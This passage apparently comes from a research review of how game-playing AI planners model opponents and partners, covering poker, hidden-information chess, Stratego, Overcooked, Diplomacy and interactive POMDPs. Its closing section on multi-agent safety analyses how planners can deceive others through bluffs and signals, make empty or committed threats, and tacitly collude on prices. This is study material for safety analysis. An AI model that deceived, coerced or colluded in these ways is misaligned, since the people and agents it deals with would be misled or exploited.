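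Pluribus builds the four continuations from its own strategy and uses the same set against everyone. They look a little like opponent models because they describe different styles of play, but Pluribus does not record how often a particular opponent folds or raises. Brown and Sandholm chose a fixed strategy partly because known methods for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to match humans in large games, and partly because a program that moves away from equilibrium to exploit someone can usually be exploited in return.

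In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. Each professional had won more than $1 million at poker. They played under fixed aliases, so they could study the habits of each opponent, including Pluribus. After a correction that reduces the effect of luck, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet), with a standard error of 2.5. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

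Both margins are only about two standard errors, so the exact win rates are uncertain. The results still show that a program can bluff well enough to beat experts without knowing anything about them. Equilibrium theory can't fully explain this success. CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, and even if it did, the equilibrium strategy could still lose.

### Kriegspiel and the cost of assuming the worst

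Kriegspiel is chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces. A referee announces captures and tells players when they have tried an illegal move. More than 10¹³ boards can be consistent with what a player has heard.

Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2006), in *Overconfidence or Paranoia?*, compared two assumptions about the opponent in this game. Their "paranoid" planner took the worst case over both the possible boards and the opponent's replies. Their "overconfident" planner assumed random moves by the opponent and averaged the results. Both examined a random sample of the possible boards and had 30 seconds per move. The planners played 500 games for each combination of search depths. The table gives the percentages of games that the overconfident planner won and lost.

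| Depth of the paranoid planner | Overconfident, depth 1 | Overconfident, depth 2 | Overconfident, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | won 8, lost 1 | won 15, lost 2 | won 12, lost 2 |
| 2 | won 22, lost 4 | won 19, lost 5 | won 16, lost 17 |
| 3 | won 24, lost 4 | won 31, lost 4 | won 16, lost 14 |

Most games were draws, partly because Parker and colleagues stopped any game that reached 160 moves, counting both sides. The overconfident planner still won more games than it lost in eight of the nine pairings, although its lead in one of those eight was too small to mean much.

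The paranoid planner rejects a move that wins on thousands of possible boards if it loses on one. It also assumes that the opponent will find the perfect reply on whichever board is worst for the planner. A real kriegspiel player may be unable to do this, because they have to choose the same move on all the boards that look alike to them.

*Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, a longer study by Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, describes what each assumption implies the opponent knows. Paranoia is equivalent to assuming that the opponent knows in advance exactly which strategy the planner will play. The equilibrium strategies of the minimax theorem guard against an opponent who knows only the probabilities with which the planner chooses among its strategies. Overconfidence is equivalent to assuming that the opponent can't tell good moves from bad. In chess the first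 two assumptions are equivalent, so nobody has to choose between them.

Parker and colleagues also hid some of the moves in three simple games that their planners could search to the end. In two of these games, the planners did equally well when nothing was hidden. The overconfident planner generally pulled ahead as the number of hidden moves grew. Random play can be a good prediction when much is hidden, even if the opponent never acts at random. For example, if the opponent has ten replies, each clearly best on a tenth of the possible boards, a planner that can't tell the boards apart should give each reply a probability of about 10%.

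Assuming that the opponent plays at random can also make deeper search less effective. Against an older kriegspiel program, the overconfident planner won 19% of games and lost 5% when it looked one move ahead, but won 10% and lost 18% when it looked three moves ahead. A deeper search applies the wrong prediction more often and has time to consider fewer boards.

Neither planner represented what the opponent believed. Hidden information made the worst-case assumption a bad one in this game, and a cruder assumption was usually enough to do better.

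### Fog-of-war chess and "I think that you think"

In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares to which their pieces can move, and they win by capturing the opponent's king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays the game better than any human.

Obscuro keeps a list of every board consistent with its observations, usually up to a million. For each move, it picks a few hundred of these boards at random, builds a game tree from them and its earlier calculations, and uses a form of CFR to look for an equilibrium. Stockfish evaluates the leaves.

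Deciding which boards belong in the tree is difficult because the planner's best move depends on what the opponent might do on boards that the opponent considers possible. The opponent's choices depend on boards that the opponent thinks the planner considers possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each reached after each side has made two moves, that are connected only through nine levels of "I think that you think". Earlier methods would have needed the whole set of connected boards, which can contain 10¹⁸ boards.

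Obscuro cuts the chain short. It removes a position from its earlier tree if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position isn't the real one. The remaining positions include those the opponent might think are real. Zhang and Sandholm point out that this makes bluffing possible, whereas a planner that assumed its opponent could see everything would have no reason to bluff.

Obscuro comes closer to reasoning about another mind than any chess engine does, because its search depends on what the opponent can rule out. But it works this out from the rules of visibility and the moves played, so it never attributes a mistaken belief to the opponent. For example, it treats a human who has forgotten a bishop that was visible three moves earlier as still knowing where it was.

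Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4 against the top-ranked player on Chess.com, who had a night between the two halves of the match to study its play. It also won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength. The program picks boards at random, so a board that the opponent could have reached only through absurd moves is as likely to be picked as one reached through sensible moves. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that choosing boards with a model of the opponent's behaviour would make the program stronger.

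### Guessing the pieces in Stratego

Stratego hides far more, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that it did so without search, which the number of hidden arrangements had made impractical.

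In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) brought search back with a program called Ataraxos. Its separate "belief network" takes what a player has seen and outputs probabilities for the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. They trained this network on games Ataraxos played against itself, using the pieces' true types as the correct answers.

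Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible boards. It tries each candidate move on them, continues the game for up to 40 moves with its own move network playing both sides, and averages the estimated results. Sokota and colleagues note that these averages approximate self-play values, whatever strategy the real opponent uses.

The network's beliefs are thus about pieces, and they rest on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. If a human advances a weak piece in a way that Ataraxos would advance only a strong one, the network will probably take the piece for a strong one, and will make the same mistake in the next game. Because humans play very differently from Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues used a training technique that helps the network cope with unfamiliar positions, but the network doesn't learn about the individual opponent.

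One of their tests shows how much playing strength depends on the assumed opponent. They trained a version that never learned to arrange its pieces and started every game from random arrangements. It was much weaker, partly because its move network had adapted to opponents whose pieces were also arranged at random.

Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, so whatever Niemeijer learned about it during the match was not enough to make up the difference in skill. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

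### Programs that learn what to track

A separate belief network may not be necessary. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play an online strategy game with hidden information, using plain self-play and rewarding only wins and losses. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The network may well track hidden forces internally, but it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

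The word "belief" in a program's description also doesn't reliably show what the program represents. Haile calls SkyNet, a program that plays Skyjo, "belief-aware". Skyjo is a card game in which many of the cards start face down. SkyNet builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses Monte Carlo tree search. It adds two outputs to MuZero's network, which predict each player's chance of winning and likely final rank. SkyNet keeps no distribution over the hidden cards or over what the other players think.

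These additions improved its play. SkyNet won up to 75.3% of games in 1,000-game matches against an ordinary MuZero program with the same amount of training. Against simple hand-written opponents, it won 72.0%, compared with 46.6% for the ordinary program. Early in training, however, SkyNet did worse than the ordinary program. Haile suggests that having to predict the winner makes the network retain useful information about hidden cards and opponents, but the win rates don't show which information it retained.

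*InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) makes it easier to see what a program represents by introducing a game with no captures, in which information is the only goal. Each turn, a player moves a piece, moves the king and then assigns probabilities to the squares where the enemy king might be. The player's score for the turn is the probability given to the correct square. Rooks and bishops give the player a view along lines, and pawns block the opponent's view.

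Murphy trained a network to make separate predictions of where the enemy king is and which squares the opponent can see, based on what a player has seen. Programs that used the first prediction to direct their pieces scored more points, and those that used the second to hide their own king gave away fewer. The best hand-designed program used both predictions.

The second prediction concerns another player's point of view, like the one subordinate chimpanzees needed when they went for food that a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see. A planner can make good use of it without representing the opponent's false beliefs.

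A program that learned its own moves by trial and error beat all the hand-designed ones. It had more trouble with the program that moved its king at random than with the one that used the same predictions and also tried to hide. Always choosing the square that the opponent is least likely to see is a fixed habit. Murphy suspects that hiding made the king's movements less random and that the learned program found a way to exploit this.

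## Planning with partners and in games of mixed interests

A planner that assumes the best reply does better than it predicted when an opponent in a zero-sum game makes a mistake, but worse when a partner does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the planner chooses a move it evaluates at 3, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, where both players receive the same payoff, the planner chooses a move it evaluates at 8, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

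Assuming the worst reply would protect the planner from this disappointment, but that assumption is hard to justify with a partner, because a partner with the same payoff as the planner would lower its own payoff by choosing that reply.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each decide what to hunt without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The table shows the planner's payoffs, and the partner's are the same with the roles reversed.

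| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Planner hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Planner hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

The worst case is 0 for stag and 3 for hare, so a worst-case planner hunts hare and has a security level of 3. Two such planners get 3 each, although both could have had 4. Each is guarding against a choice its partner has little reason to make, since a partner who hunts hare while the planner hunts stag gets 3 instead of 4.

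Calculating an equilibrium doesn't determine what the planner should hunt either, because the game has one equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. If the planner follows the first and its partner follows the second, the planner gets 0. The minimax theorem rules out this problem only in two-player zero-sum games.

A planner that predicts its partner can do better. If p is the chance that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4p on average, which is more than 3 when p is above 3/4. If the partner hunted stag on nine of the last ten days, the planner can estimate p as 0.9, which makes hunting stag worth 3.6. For this calculation, the planner needs only a prediction of the partner's move, not the reason for it.

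### When a prediction has to rest on beliefs

The partner faces the same sum. It will hunt stag only if it thinks the planner is more than 75% likely to do so.

Suppose someone wrongly tells the partner that the planner will hunt hare from now on. The partner now puts the chance that the planner will hunt stag at only 50%, which lowers its own expected payoff from stag to 2, so it decides to hunt hare. The planner has heard about the rumour. If it only counts the partner's moves over the last ten days, it still hunts stag and gets 0, and it has no reason to correct the partner's belief. If it represents that false belief, it can hunt hare and get 3, or tell the partner the truth and probably get 4.

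As in the chimpanzee experiments, a planner that had seen this partner react to earlier rumours could use a rule based on that behaviour instead of modelling the partner's belief. It has to model beliefs only when it has seen no comparable behaviour.

### Three or more players

With more than two players, interests usually overlap in part, since two players can both gain at a third's expense. The paranoid algorithm ignores this overlap and treats all the other players as working together against the planner, as in the pessimistic approach described earlier. This reduces the game to a two-player zero-sum game, so the planner can use alpha-beta pruning. In the maxⁿ algorithm, which Luckhardt and Irani published in 1986, each player instead chooses the move with the highest score for that player.

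An example from Sturtevant and Bowling shows how the two differ. The planner has three moves, and another player then chooses between two outcomes. Each pair gives the planner's score followed by the other player's. (A third player also receives a score but makes no choice that matters here.)

| Planner's move | Outcomes | Paranoid value | Maxⁿ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 3) or (6, 1) | 1 | 1 |
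| Middle | (6, 4) or (3, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Right | (6, 4) or (1, 4) | 1 | 6 |

The paranoid planner plays Middle. The maxⁿ planner plays Right, which it values at 6, but it could get 1 instead. The other player gets 4 in both cases, so its preferences don't determine which one occurs. Maxⁿ breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome listed first, so its value for Right doesn't reflect the risk.

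Sturtevant and Bowling's algorithm, soft-maxⁿ, keeps both results. It discards an outcome only when the player to move definitely prefers another, so the set for Right is {6, 1} and the set for Middle is {3}. The planner can then use any rule to choose between them. Comparing averages favours Right, 3.5 to 3, and comparing worst cases favours Middle, 3 to 1.

Soft-maxⁿ can handle uncertainty about players' preferences in the same way. In three-player Spades, it assumed only that players preferred making their bids to missing them, and made no assumption about whether they wanted extra tricks. Against the trick-maximising opponents described earlier, a planner that avoided extra tricks won 53.5% of games with soft-maxⁿ, compared with 59.0% with a correct opponent model and 44.0% with a wrong one. Against opponents who also avoided extra tricks and expected everyone else to do the same, the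 soft-maxⁿ planner won 46.0%, compared with 37.2% for a planner that wrongly modelled them as maximising tricks.

The planner can also rule out types of opponent during play. If an opponent avoids an extra trick they could have taken, the planner can conclude that they are not maximising tricks. In a test of 900 hands with three types of player, this reasoning eliminated a type in about one hand in six, which is frequent enough to help in a game that lasts 15 hands on average. People may be less consistent, so a planner that eliminates types this strictly could end up with none left.

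These planners represent what other players want. The cards were face up, so nobody could be mistaken about who held what.

Monte Carlo tree search can also handle mixed interests if each player has its own selection rule, which favors moves that raise that player's score. Phan (2021), in *Searching with Opponent-Awareness*, adds a term to these rules that estimates how one player's choice will change what the others learn to choose later in the search. Planners with this term were more likely to cooperate in the games Phan tested, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The advantage was greatest with many agents. But all the players in a game used the same rule, so the tests don't show how such a planner would do with a partner that reasons differently.

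### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested planners and learning programs in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points.

One of the programs, a search-based planner, worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first action, observed its partner's action, and planned again. In the plan, it chose its partner's actions by its own standards, much as minimax chooses the opponent's replies.

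In one situation, the pot needs another onion and a finished soup is waiting. The best plan is for the human to add the onion while the planner fetches a plate. But the human is already close to the plates and seems about to take one. The planner predicts that the human will turn round for the onion, because that would be best, so both go for a plate and neither gets the onion.

Carroll and colleagues paired the planner with a neural network trained to imitate people. The planner did much worse with this partner than with a copy of itself, with which it had done very well, apparently in large part because it expected efficient movement and people are slower. The team's score improved when the planner was given an exact copy of the imitation network to plan with. But a different imitation network, trained on other games between people, could make the result much worse because the planner got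 stuck in loops. They ran these planning tests in only two of their five kitchens because the others required too much computation.

Programs that learned by trial and error were less sensitive to errors in the model. In a study with 60 people, each person played with one program in all five kitchens. In three kitchens, a program trained with an imitation network as its partner scored higher than two programs trained only with other programs. In the other two kitchens, it scored about as well as the better of those programs. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the programs trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

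The imitation network predicts the probabilities of a person's next action and has no separate representation of what the person believes, so the improvement came from predicting moves. Training with a more erratic partner could in principle explain the improvement by itself, but Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because training with a varied population of programs did not solve the problem.

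*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared play by imitation networks with the original human games, using measures such as the share of deliveries each cook made, and found that the networks did not cover the full range of human behaviour. Researchers have since looked for more varied training partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes fictitious co-play, which uses many self-play programs saved at different stages of training so that their skill varies. The paper's own method trains a network on simulated or human play to generate new partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) moved the tests with people to the two most complex kitchens, one of which lets partners cook two different dishes.

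### Diplomacy and human-anchored search

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player can order a unit to support someone else's attack. Only one player can win, but it is almost impossible to win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other.

Self-play works badly in games of mixed interests. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that players can cooperate in very many ways, and people may use only a few of them. A program that has played only against copies of itself may settle on ways that no human would recognise. DORA, an earlier program trained by self-play, beat the best humans in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly with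 others in the full seven-player version.

Bakhtin and colleagues built on a method that keeps the search close to human play. Let τ be the probabilities that an imitation network gives to a player's possible actions, and π the player's strategy. In the search, each player tries to maximise

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u is the player's expected score, D measures how far the strategy departs from human play, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. After many rounds of search, the probability of an action a becomes proportional to

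τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's average value. Suppose people hold their position 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. With λ at 0.1 it is 40%, and with λ at 0.01 it is over 99.9%.

The program Diplodocus isn't given the λ that fits each player. On most turns, it predicts the others' actions with a mixture of values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chooses its own with λ at 0.0001. It therefore predicts that others will play roughly like humans who notice some better moves, while it plays close to its best response. The calculation also treats all the other players as equally ignorant of which value Diplodocus uses.

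Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The table also includes results from games against a mixed population of programs.

| Program | Basis for predicting others | Average score with people | Average score with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, two versions | Human-anchored search | 27% and 26% | 28% and 29% |
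| BRBot | Imitation of humans alone | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | Self-play | 13% | 13% |

An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. Each program played only 50 games with people, and the standard errors are three or four percentage points, so Diplodocus's lead over BRBot in the tournament could be due to chance. The lead is clear in the games with programs, where the standard errors are one point. Most of the advantage over DORA came from better predictions of moves, since none of these programs tracked what a particular player believed.

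Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which combined human-anchored planning with a language model and negotiated with people in the full version of Diplomacy. It predicted what other players would do from the conversations and the board.

### Planning over types

A planner can also start with several descriptions of another agent and use the agent's behaviour to choose between them. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) tests this in a grid world where each agent has to reach a goal without hitting the others. The planner doesn't know the other agents' goals, so it has one description, or "type", for each possible goal. Each type takes the shortest path to its goal, with occasional random moves.

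The planner updates the probability of each type with Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be north or east, and the agent moves towards its goal 90% of the time and in the other direction 10%. After one move north, the probability that its goal is north is 90%. After two, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%.

Zhu and Lin call these probabilities the planner's beliefs, but they concern only the other agent's goal. The types can't represent an agent that wrongly thinks a corridor is clear, and the planner assumes that the others don't learn or respond to earlier events.

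They compared 13 planners. One relatively simple planner used a worst-case rule for the next step only. It ruled out any action that could lead to a collision under any possible moves by the other agents, then took the shortest remaining route. It also planned a route around any agent that had stood still for long enough. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal among mostly goal-directed agents. A collision counts as the maximum number of steps for the map, which is 48, 144 or 256.

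| Agents | Planner that ignores others | One-step worst-case planner | Best search over types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 88.5 | 35.5 | 56.0 |
| 50 | 182.0 | 74.6 | 119.3 |

With four agents, a planner that predicted the others' actions did about as well as a worst-case planner that avoided every possible collision. With 20, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations of actions at each step, too many for the predictive planner to examine, so it used a Monte Carlo search and did worse than the worst-case planner. The worst-case planner also did better when the others sometimes chased it, averaging 40.6 steps with 20 agents, compared with 64.0 for the search.

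Worst-case reasoning works here even though the agents are mostly not trying to harm each other. It applies only to collisions in the next step, and avoiding one usually requires a short wait or detour. In the stag hunt, however, a planner that assumes the worst misses the better outcome altogether.

The types don't have to be written in advance. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, had a language model suggest hypotheses about another agent's strategy in words, and then scored each hypothesis by its predictions. With r at 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, the update to a hypothesis's value V is

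V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V).

The program relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. Starting from 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row, after which one wrong prediction lowers V from 0.76 to 0.23. Across 30 scenarios, including cooking together and a prisoner's dilemma, the program beat other language-model agents in most cases. Each update took eight calls to the language model until a hypothesis passed the threshold, and two afterwards. Cross and colleagues call this part a theory of mind module, but it keeps whichever hypothesis predicts behaviour best, even if that hypothesis doesn't mention beliefs.

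### Interactive POMDPs

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an agent can't see the full state of the world and acts on probabilities instead. Planning over types is a problem of this kind, where the hidden part is the other agents' types. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended the idea to interactive POMDPs, where the hidden part can include another agent's beliefs.

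The beliefs come in levels. A level-0 agent assigns probabilities only to states of the world and treats other agents as part of the world. A level-1 agent also assigns probabilities to which level-0 agent it is dealing with, including what that agent believes. A level-2 agent does the same for level-1 agents, and so on.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrated the framework with a puzzle about two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. Two agents can each listen for growls or open a door, and each may hear a creak when the other opens one. Both sounds can be misleading. Once either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. The planner therefore benefits from predicting whether the other agent is about to open a door. Since that depends on growls only the other agent heard, estimating the other agent's beliefs helps with the prediction.

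The computation required grows quickly with each level. If every agent considers ten possible models of the other, a level-3 planner must solve 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 decision problems in addition to its own. Zhu and Lin note that even an ordinary POMDP of the kind they studied can be solved exactly only when it is tiny. Stopping at a low level saves computation but can leave a planner open to manipulation by an agent that reasons more deeply.

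### A theory-of-mind planner on a small grid

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from those it attributes to another agent. In active inference, agents choose actions both for their expected usefulness and for the information they are likely to provide. At each step, the planner predicts what the other agent would do given that agent's goals and supposed beliefs. It then considers its own possible actions, predicts what each agent would observe, and updates both sets of beliefs before looking further ahead.

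Pitliya and colleagues tested a planner with theory of mind in two tasks on a grid of nine squares. In the first, two agents had to swap corners. When neither had theory of mind, both took the shortest path through the centre, collided and got stuck. The theory-of-mind planner predicted that the other agent would be in the centre and went around. In the second task, both agents knew of the same apple. Two agents without theory of mind both went for it and only one got it, while the theory-of-mind planner left it to the other agent and found another apple.

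The tests are small demonstrations, without averages over repeated runs. Pitliya and colleagues gave the planner the other agent's goals. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Neither task shows a benefit from modelling beliefs in particular. In the corner task, the ordinary agent assumed that the other would move at random, so it could predict almost nothing useful about the other's moves. The agents could see each other's positions, and a planner that expected the other to take the shortest path would also have gone round. In the apple task, both agents started with the same knowledge, so expecting the other to head for the known apple would have been enough.

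A small change to the apple task would distinguish the two abilities. If the known apple disappeared and only the planner observed this, a planner that assumes the other agent shares its information would predict that the agent will search elsewhere. A planner that models beliefs would predict that the agent will go to the empty corner, and could search the other squares without competition. Pitliya and colleagues' planner can store such a false belief, but neither of their tasks required it to use one.

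## What the distinction changes in multi-agent safety analysis

Suppose a safety analyst has to decide whether a negotiating program is fit to deal with people and other programs. The analyst could examine which messages the program can send, which offers it can make, and how these affect what the others do next. The analyst could also ask whether the program represents what the others believe. The experiments on chimpanzees and chess networks showed that this is much harder to find out, so it matters whether the answer would change the analyst's decision.

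### How a belief enters the calculation

In a planner that searches over fixed options, the other agent's reply follows directly from the planner's move. The planner may assume the worst reply, or it may look up the likeliest one in a table of past replies. In a planner that models beliefs, the move first changes what the other agent believes, and the new belief then changes the reply.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, express the value of influencing someone in this way as a product of three effects:

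(effect of the action on the belief) × (effect of the belief on behaviour) × (effect of the behaviour on the planner's payoff).

Suppose a message raises a buyer's confidence in a product by 20 percentage points, each point of confidence raises the chance of a sale by half a point, and a sale is worth 10. The message is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. A planner with a table of past replies can learn that the message is worth 1 on average. But it can't work out that the message is worth nothing with buyers who are already convinced unless it has met such buyers before.

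### A war game in which defending is a signal

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a small war game to show how an agent can mislead another. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows which, but its opponent doesn't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the opponent spares it, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. A weak signaller's scores are therefore:

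| | Opponent attacks | Opponent doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller retreats | 1 | 3 |
| Weak signaller defends | 0 | 2 |

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. The opponent can't do better either, because both types defend, so it can't tell them apart by seeing a defence, and not attacking a defender is right nine times in ten.

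What a weak signaller does depends on how it plans:

- A worst-case planner allows for an attack after either move. It retreats, because 1 is more than 0, and so reveals its weakness.
- A planner with a table of past replies expects the opponent to spare defenders. It defends and gets 2.
- A planner that models beliefs also defends, because it expects the opponent to take a defender for strong.

A planner that uses the table and one that models beliefs choose the same move until something unfamiliar changes what the opponent believes. Suppose a scout has just told the opponent that the signaller is probably weak, so the opponent will attack even if the signaller defends. As the signaller, the planner with the table still defends and gets 0. A planner that models beliefs and knows about the scout can retreat and get 1, or try to discredit the scout first.

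A fixed-option planner can therefore mislead other agents without representing their beliefs. To do so, its search tree must contain a fact hidden from them, a move they can see, and a prediction of how they will respond to it. Allowing for every possible response isn't enough, since the worst-case planner did that and still gave itself away.

### Competing definitions of deception

Whether the planner with the table deceives its opponent depends on how deception is defined. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. If doing this intentionally requires aiming to affect what the other believes, the planner doesn't deceive its opponent, because its calculation never refers to beliefs.

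Sahbane, Ward and Åslund use a definition that Ward developed with three other colleagues, which keeps the words "belief" and "intention" but defines both by behaviour. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game with arrows showing what affects what. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act otherwise had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. One agent deceives another about a statement if:

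- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other falsely believes the statement, and
- it doesn't believe the statement itself.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it doesn't attack, just as if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The signaller defends in order to prevent an attack, because it would rather retreat and get 3 if the opponent were certain not to attack. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. An analyst can establish all this without looking inside the signaller.

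However, the behavioural test has some odd results. A signaller that always defends also counts as not believing that it is weak, although it can see that it is. The opponent counts as believing that the signaller is strong, although it only assigns this the correct probability of 90%.

Functional definitions put less weight on what the deceiver intends. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human, and don't require the system to have literal beliefs or goals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, set three conditions for a deceptive signal: the receiver's action at least potentially benefits the sender, the action is a reasonable response to what the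 receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own.

### Is an equilibrium bluff deceptive?

In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker described earlier, player 1 always bets with the King and bets with the Jack a third of the time. If player 2 has the Queen and faces a bet, it assigns a probability of 1/4 to player 1 having the Jack, and folds two thirds of the time. Suppose player 1 bets with the Jack and player 2 folds the Queen.

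If deception requires an aim concerning beliefs, whether a bluff is deceptive depends on who is betting. A program that found its bluffing frequency through counterfactual regret minimisation adjusted the frequency according to its results and never aimed to make anyone think it had the King. A person who bets the Jack hoping player 2 will think they have the King is deceiving player 2, even if the cards and frequencies are the same.

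On the behavioural definition, player 2 falsely believes that player 1 has the King, because it folds, as it would have done if it had seen the King, and would have called if it had seen the Jack. The bluff also seems intentional in the required sense. If player 2 never folded, bluffing would lose 2 chips and checking only 1, so bluffing is worth considering only because player 2 might fold. But if player 2 had randomly chosen to call, it would have counted as believing that player 1 had the Jack, and player 1 would not have deceived it, even though player 2's probability for the Jack is 1/4 in both cases.

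Park and colleagues list Pluribus's bluffs among their examples of AI deception. A bluff would count as deceptive in a human, so it passes their practical test. It fits their formal definition less well. Over many hands, a quarter of player 1's bets come from Jacks, as player 2 believes, so player 2's beliefs are not systematically false, although they are misleading in each hand where player 1 bluffs.

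The bluff also meets Chen and colleagues' three conditions. The fold benefits player 1, folding is reasonable given player 2's probabilities, and player 1 knows that it doesn't have the King. On their own, though, the conditions also cover a bet with the King that player 2 calls with the Queen. The call benefits player 1, calling is as reasonable as folding, and player 2 gives a probability of 1/4 to player 1 having the Jack when it doesn't. The two bets affect player 2's belief differently, and Chen and colleagues say elsewhere that a deceptive signal has to cause the false belief. Either bet lowers the probability that player 2 gives to the Jack from 1/2 to 1/4, which moves player 2 further from the truth when player 1 has the Jack and closer to it when player 1 has the King.

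The behavioural and functional definitions are useful for safety because people can check whether a system meets them. But they class a bluff between willing poker players with fraud, so we can infer little from the label "deceptive" about how much harm a system does.

### Threats

A threat can work without any false belief. Suppose a planner can demand 5 from a target and harm the target if it refuses. The harm lowers the target's payoff by 10 and the planner's by 1. Once the target has refused, the planner does better to walk away with 0 than to carry out the threat and lose 1, so a target that foresees this will refuse.

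Suppose the planner can also commit itself in advance, for example by starting an automatic system that it can't switch off. The target would rather pay 5 than lose 10, so the planner gets 5. A search finds this plan if the tree contains the commitment and each player picks what is best for itself, as in maxⁿ. A worst-case planner would not commit, because it would then lose 1 if the target refused.

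*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a commitment. The Soviet Union built an automated system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. The paper also points out that a commitment is credible only if others believe it will take effect. The search above assumed that others would believe this.

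A planner that models the target's belief has more options. If the target thinks the planner is committed with probability p, the target expects to lose 10p by refusing and will pay when p is above 1/2. The planner can make an empty threat, trying to raise p without committing itself. It can also notice that the target hasn't heard about a real commitment, in which case the commitment is useless and dangerous.

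### Collusion

Two petrol stations set a high or a low price each day. They earn 3 each if both prices are high and 1 each if both are low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Suppose a planner runs one station and predicts that its competitor will copy the planner's price from the day before. Over ten days, starting from high prices, the planner earns 30 by keeping its price high and 4 + 9 × 1 = 13 by keeping it low. Its best ten-day plan is to undercut only on the last day. If it makes a new ten-day plan every morning, the planned undercut is always nine days away, so drivers keep paying the high price. A worst-case planner would charge the low price, since it earns at least 1 that way and might otherwise earn nothing.

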